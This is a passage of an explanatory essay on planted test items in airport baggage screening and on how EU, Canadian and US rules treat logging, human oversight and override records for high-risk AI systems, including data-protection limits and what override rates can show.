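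In another experiment, some students searched for both letters but saw only one in the planted displays, and their detection of the other didn't improve. Planting only images of guns might therefore do little to help airport screeners detect knives. At the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, roughly 60% of the planted images showed bombs and the rest showed guns, knives and other items.

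Chen and Howe (2016) had less encouraging results in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They compared having two people read every image, a common practice in breast screening, with having one person read it and using the time saved for planted targets. The images were artificial and the readers weren't radiologists. In the more realistic of two experiments, planting targets raised both hits and false alarms, and the readers were not clearly better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe had hoped to run a clinical trial next but advised against one. Only seven pairs of readers did the initial double reading in each experiment, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

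TIP may also plant too few items to have the same effect. Planting raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40% in Becker's experiment with 32 students, and from 4% to 44% in Chen and Howe's. The airport planted items in 2.9% of bag images, which is about how often targets appear in many experiments that show people missing rare targets.

Evidence from airports can't settle whether planted items make screeners better at detecting threats. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted items shown to 728 screeners over four years and found that the average hit rate rose. Experience, training or better recruitment may have improved the screeners' skill. The screeners may also have come to recognise the planted images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of the images a year. The study had no comparison group that worked without planted items.

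### How many planted cases make a fair test

The evidence is stronger for using TIP to measure screeners' performance. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' TIP hit rates with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation above average had nearly 1.5 times an average screener's odds of finding the item, which would raise the detection rate from 79% to about 85%.

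A single screener's score can be very imprecise, though. Suppose an airport retrains anyone who scores below 80%, and a screener's true hit rate is 85%. If all planted items are equally hard, the screener has a 17% chance of scoring below 80% on 20 items. On 100 items, the chance is about 7%.

Buser and colleagues measured this problem as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability:

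kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

About 100 items gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Doubling the number to 200 would raise it to 0.82. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory training. By the last six months of the study, most screeners scored so well that it took 324 items to reach 0.8, and 82% of them had not seen that many. Replacing the easiest images would make the scores more informative again.

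Planting more cases improves the measurement but takes up more of the operators' time. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, readers averaged 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target when they knew about the planted cases, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Some of the extra time may have gone into a more careful search, but it would lengthen the queues at a busy checkpoint.

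Planting many cases also changes what people expect. This is part of the aim with baggage screeners, but it could do harm with proctors, because a proctor who has just fallen for several false alerts may start to reject genuine ones. A company that wants to know how its proctors normally behave should plant few cases and pool the results across the team. It will then learn whether the instructions work long before it can judge any one proctor.

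### Fake items that look fake

Screeners have said they sometimes spot a planted item because it looks artificial. It may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle when everything else in the tray is straight. A high hit rate could therefore reflect skill at spotting fakes.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested whether image artifacts affect detection, using 83 screeners and 600 TIP images from an airport. Almost one image in six was badly aligned, which made the planted item easier to detect. Items that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to detect, perhaps because a screener has to notice the item before noticing that its position is impossible. The researchers estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without the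 alignment problem, so the distortion is small.

A larger distortion comes from planting items in bags that are too easy to screen. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest bags, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. They recommend planting more items in moderately complex bags. Artificial-looking images were also about a quarter as common in those bags as in the whole set.

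Even realistic test images become familiar to screeners. In *Airport security contradictions*, Bassetti (2017) observed and interviewed security guards at an Italian airport between 2013 and 2015. One guard correctly identified a planted image that she and a colleague remembered as "the three balls", but neither knew what kind of bomb, if any, it represented.

Covert tests with real objects avoid these problems and also cover hand searches and pat-downs. They remind screeners that a bag without a planted item can still contain a real one. But someone has to carry the items through the checkpoint, and the airport's screeners averaged only two or three tests each in four years. Covert tests therefore can't replace TIP for regular practice.

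### When staff feel trapped

The guards at the Italian airport generally approved of TIP and discussed new images with one another. Then, in autumn 2013, the X-ray supplier added many everyday objects to the planted images, such as nail files and bottles of liquid, including some that passengers were allowed to carry. At the same time, the security company began to punish guards who detected less than 80% of planted items in a month with unpaid extra hours or lower pay, while the three best guards got fuel vouchers worth €50.

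Guards photographed images they considered unfair and showed one another their warning letters. Many began to press the TIP button for nearly every container except trays holding only shoes or a laptop. This protected their scores, because a needless press did not count as a miss, but it also stopped the belt and lengthened the queues. The guards argued that it was safer, too. One said she might otherwise be so busy wondering whether a packet of sweets was planted that she would forget the knife.

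After union meetings and a complaint to the labour inspectorate, the company replaced the punishments with a notice and two hours of extra training. The guards kept pressing the button. Their scores still counted in the test they had to retake every three years, the everyday objects were still among the images, and their local manager had accepted the habit.

Bassetti studied one airport, and the two changes happened at the same time, so her account can't show how much each contributed. It does suggest that introducing planted tests as training is easier than fixing them after staff have learned to defend themselves against them. Telling people that tests happen, without saying which cases are planted, would at least avoid the charge of deception. Chen and Howe told their readers about the planted images because they thought a clinic could not deceive its radiologists, and planting still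 changed how the readers responded.

A score that counted false alarms would also have exposed the button-pressing. False alarms are hard to count with ordinary TIP, because a screener who stops a bag without a planted item may have found a real bottle of liquid. Some systems show complete, pre-recorded bag images, including images of bags known to be harmless, so they can record both misses and false alarms. These systems work only where the screener can't see that the bag on the belt doesn't match the image, as with checked luggage.

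## Laws on logging, oversight and feedback loops

European Union rules require extra training for airport screeners who miss too many planted items. The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, sets no such threshold. It requires logs, human oversight and monitoring for "high-risk" systems but does not specify most of the details, including whether anyone has to record overrides.

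High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and some safety components of products such as medical devices. Retail pricing tools and coding assistants are mostly not classed as high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Provision | Who must act | Main duty | What it leaves open |
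|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Which events, for most systems |
| Article 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | How well they must do this in practice |
| Article 15(4) | Provider | Limit feedback loops in systems that continue to learn | What counts as continuing to learn |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Assign competent staff with authority, monitor the system and keep its logs | How to test whether staff oversee it well |
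| Article 72 | Provider | Collect and review experience of the system in use | How far this must include overrides |

If an employer uses a tool that ranks job applicants, the provider has to build in logging and a way to override the ranking. The employer has to give its recruiters the training and authority to override it, and inform the provider of any risks. The provider then reviews experience from the tool's use. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, this should help the provider improve the system or correct it in good time. But Article 72 does not clearly oblige the employer to share a full override log, so the provider may never learn how often recruiters overrode the ranking.

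### The postponement, and a reason not to retrain

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Articles 12, 14, 15 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those in medical devices.

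The postponement does not cover Article 72, but it covers the rules that define a high-risk system, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect yet. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans.

Aircraft and cars come mainly under their own safety laws, and the amendment moved machinery, which can include industrial robots, into the same group. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

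A system on the market before its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption could discourage retraining. A company with an older hiring tool might leave known errors uncorrected for fear that retraining the model would count as a significant design change. The amendment does not specify whether retraining the same model on new data counts as one.

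Providers of new systems can avoid some of this uncertainty. The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* limits "substantial modification" to changes that the provider did not plan in its first assessment of the system. A provider that intends to learn from overrides should therefore describe the planned updates, and their limits, in that assessment.

### Whether the law requires an override log

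The European Commission's *Article 12* requires systems to be able to log events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. It doesn't mention overrides or the reasons for them. It sets a minimum list of fields to log only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places. The list includes who verified each result but not whether that person disagreed with it.

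There is a good argument for logging overrides anyway, since one purpose of the log is to find faults and overrides may be the first sign of one. For example, recruiters might keep moving up applicants with foreign degrees whom the tool ranked near the bottom. But Article 12 is about tracing how the system functions, and an override can happen outside the system, as when a recruiter telephones the applicant whom the tool ranked sixtieth. One could reasonably expect a provider to record an override made in its own software, but the case for requiring a reason for the override is weaker.

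*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that where people and AI work together, logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough for compliance, because many serious failures arise in delegation and oversight. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a checklist that covers how an employer logs overrides and whether human disagreement feeds into system updates. aai-institute's *Record Keeping*, a practical guide, also suggests recording users' changes. These recommendations are sensible, but the Act itself does not contain them.

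Companies will need some record to prove that they oversee their automated systems. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not enough. It recommends documenting the named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

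Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months may be too short to learn from overrides. If a lender rejects the system's advice and the borrower defaults two years later, the lender can judge the override only if it still has the log entry. The Act allows longer storage, but the lender has to justify it under data-protection law.

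### Feedback loops the wording may miss

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after sale. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of biased outputs influencing future inputs.

A hiring tool that updates itself every night from recruiters' clicks clearly fits this description. A hospital model that engineers refit once a year is a harder case. Its warnings change the outcomes that the next version learns from, but arguably the system itself doesn't continue to learn, because the engineers are producing a new version. The word "biased" is also a poor fit, because a correct warning that saves a patient can distort the training data too. A hospital would be wise to check for the loop whether or not the rule applies, since the danger to patients is the same.

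The 2026 amendment makes it easier to check whether a system or its users treat ethnic groups differently. Such a check may require data on ethnicity, which EU law specially protects. The new Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk systems use this data where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs. They must meet strict conditions, including deleting the data once they have corrected the bias. An employer could use the data to check whether its recruiters' overrides disadvantage one group before anyone trains a model on those overrides, though Article 4a does not require this check.

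### Canada asks directly, and the United States recommends

Canada's federal government comes closer to requiring an override log. Departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions about people. Versions published up to 2025 asked whether the system allowed human overrides and whether the department had a process for logging them.

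The questionnaire adds up points for a project's risks and, separately, for the measures that reduce them. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for such measures, its risk score falls by 15%, which can mean fewer requirements. Keeping a log helps, but it is only one item among many, so a department can answer "no" and still go ahead. A department could also answer "yes" without ever checking whether the overrides were right, because the question only covers whether a log exists. Departments must publish their results, so outsiders can see which of them claim to keep a log. The scheme does not apply to private companies.

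In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first version of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends monitoring plans that include ways to collect users' input and to handle appeals and overrides, but it doesn't specify what an override record should contain or how long to keep it. Some rules for particular industries are stricter, such as California's reporting rules for self-driving cars.

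### A log of the system is also a log of the staff

To retrain an operator, an instructor needs to know which decisions that person made, how long each one took and which were wrong. A manager could use the same information to rank or dismiss staff.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to an override log if someone can link its entries to a person. Replacing names with staff numbers doesn't change this as long as someone holds the key that matches numbers to names. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and its Article 26 makes the six-month minimum for keeping logs subject to data-protection law.

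The GDPR allows employers to log their staff's overrides and errors under certain conditions. The employer needs a legal basis, and consent is usually a poor one because employees can't easily refuse. It must tell staff what it collects and why, collect no more than that purpose requires, and delete the data once it is no longer needed. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for staff, the employer must assess its impact before starting.

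An organisation that wants to retrain both an automated system and its operators should state both purposes at the start and separate the data. If a hospital collects override comments to repair its alerts and a manager later wants to use them to find slow nurses, the hospital cannot assume that the original justification covers this new purpose. Engineers can often repair a rule using entries without names, while an instructor may need one person's entries for a few weeks. Separating the data is harder if engineers want to give more weight to skilled operators, as Singh and colleagues propose, because they need to follow each person's decisions over time. Replacing names with codes would let them do this without seeing the names. Airlines use a similar arrangement to protect pilots.

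If an employer uses AI to score operators on their overrides, that tool could itself be high-risk and need its own logs and human oversight, because Annex III of the EU AI Act also covers AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must notify affected workers and their representatives when they use a high-risk system at work. In Germany, employees in many workplaces elect a works council, and section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires the employer to reach an agreement with it on the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. German courts apply this rule to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it would normally cover an override log with user names.

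A works council's right depends on what data the employer can see. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer had no access to the data from those accounts.

An agreement with a works council could let instructors see names, keep the log out of disciplinary proceedings and set a date for deletion. These limits can remove useful evidence, such as review times that would reveal rubber-stamping, but they can also make the remaining data more reliable. The guards at the Italian airport pressed the button for almost every container once their scores affected their pay, and operators who fear that their override log will be used against them could protect themselves in similar ways.

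### What an override rate can prove

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts this with the AI Act's requirement for effective oversight. A clerk who must approve every decision is part of the process but may approve them without checking. A supervisor who watches the system and can step in may protect people better, despite not being involved in most decisions.

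The Commission has taken a similar view in draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that, under these guidelines, a system remains high-risk if the person added to it cannot in fact overturn its output. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A lender whose staff almost never depart from the score may therefore struggle to show that its staff make the decisions. This gives the lender a reason to want some overrides on record, whether or not those overrides are right.

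The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses VioGén in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). This Spanish system estimates the risk of further domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, officers who override 5% of its recommendations could be catching all of its errors or none.

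A low override rate can prove that oversight is failing if an auditor has an independent estimate of the system's errors. Suppose the system is wrong in 20% of cases and staff override 5%. Even if every override is right, staff let through errors in 15% of all cases. No override rate can prove that oversight is working, because staff who override 20% of cases might be rejecting only correct outputs.

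A target for overrides would make override logs less reliable. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and staff catch them all. If their employer demands an override rate of 10%, they must also reject 50 correct outputs. Oversight would look more active in the log, but half of the overrides would be wrong, and a model trained on them would learn those mistakes.

Pressure not to override an algorithm is just as harmful as pressure to override it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A low override rate in those offices would be better evidence of how managers treated overrides than of how well the algorithm worked.

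Even attentive staff who are free to override an AI may do so for the wrong reasons. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some got recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and some from an AI without that design. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

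The EDPS suggests that auditors look at the conditions behind the rate:

- **Independent judgement.** Auditors should check whether operators would do better to record their own view before seeing the system's output.
- **Time and tools.** They should find out whether operators have enough time and information to step in, and whether the interface causes alert fatigue.
- **Training and culture.** They should examine whether staff learn to question the system, and whether the organisation welcomes it when they do.

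The EDPS paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so these recommendations are not tests of compliance with the AI Act. They also show whether good oversight is possible, not whether it happens. To check whether it happens, auditors need to compare a sample of decisions with ground truth, including decisions where the operator agreed with the system. The EDPS recommends choosing a sample that represents different groups of people and checking more of the cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. This review happens after the decisions are made, so it can't protect the people in the sample, but the findings can be used to update the system and train staff.

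Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This standard is better than counting interventions but harder to measure, because someone has to estimate what would have happened without the overseer.

When an audit finds that an operator missed an error, retraining that person may be the wrong response. The EDPS warns against scapegoating operators and would first ask why the system produced so many alerts or why the procedures gave so little guidance. When training is needed, it recommends showing operators real examples of the system's failures, since research has found that experiencing failures in training can reduce automation bias. An organisation that has checked its override log against ground truth already has such examples.
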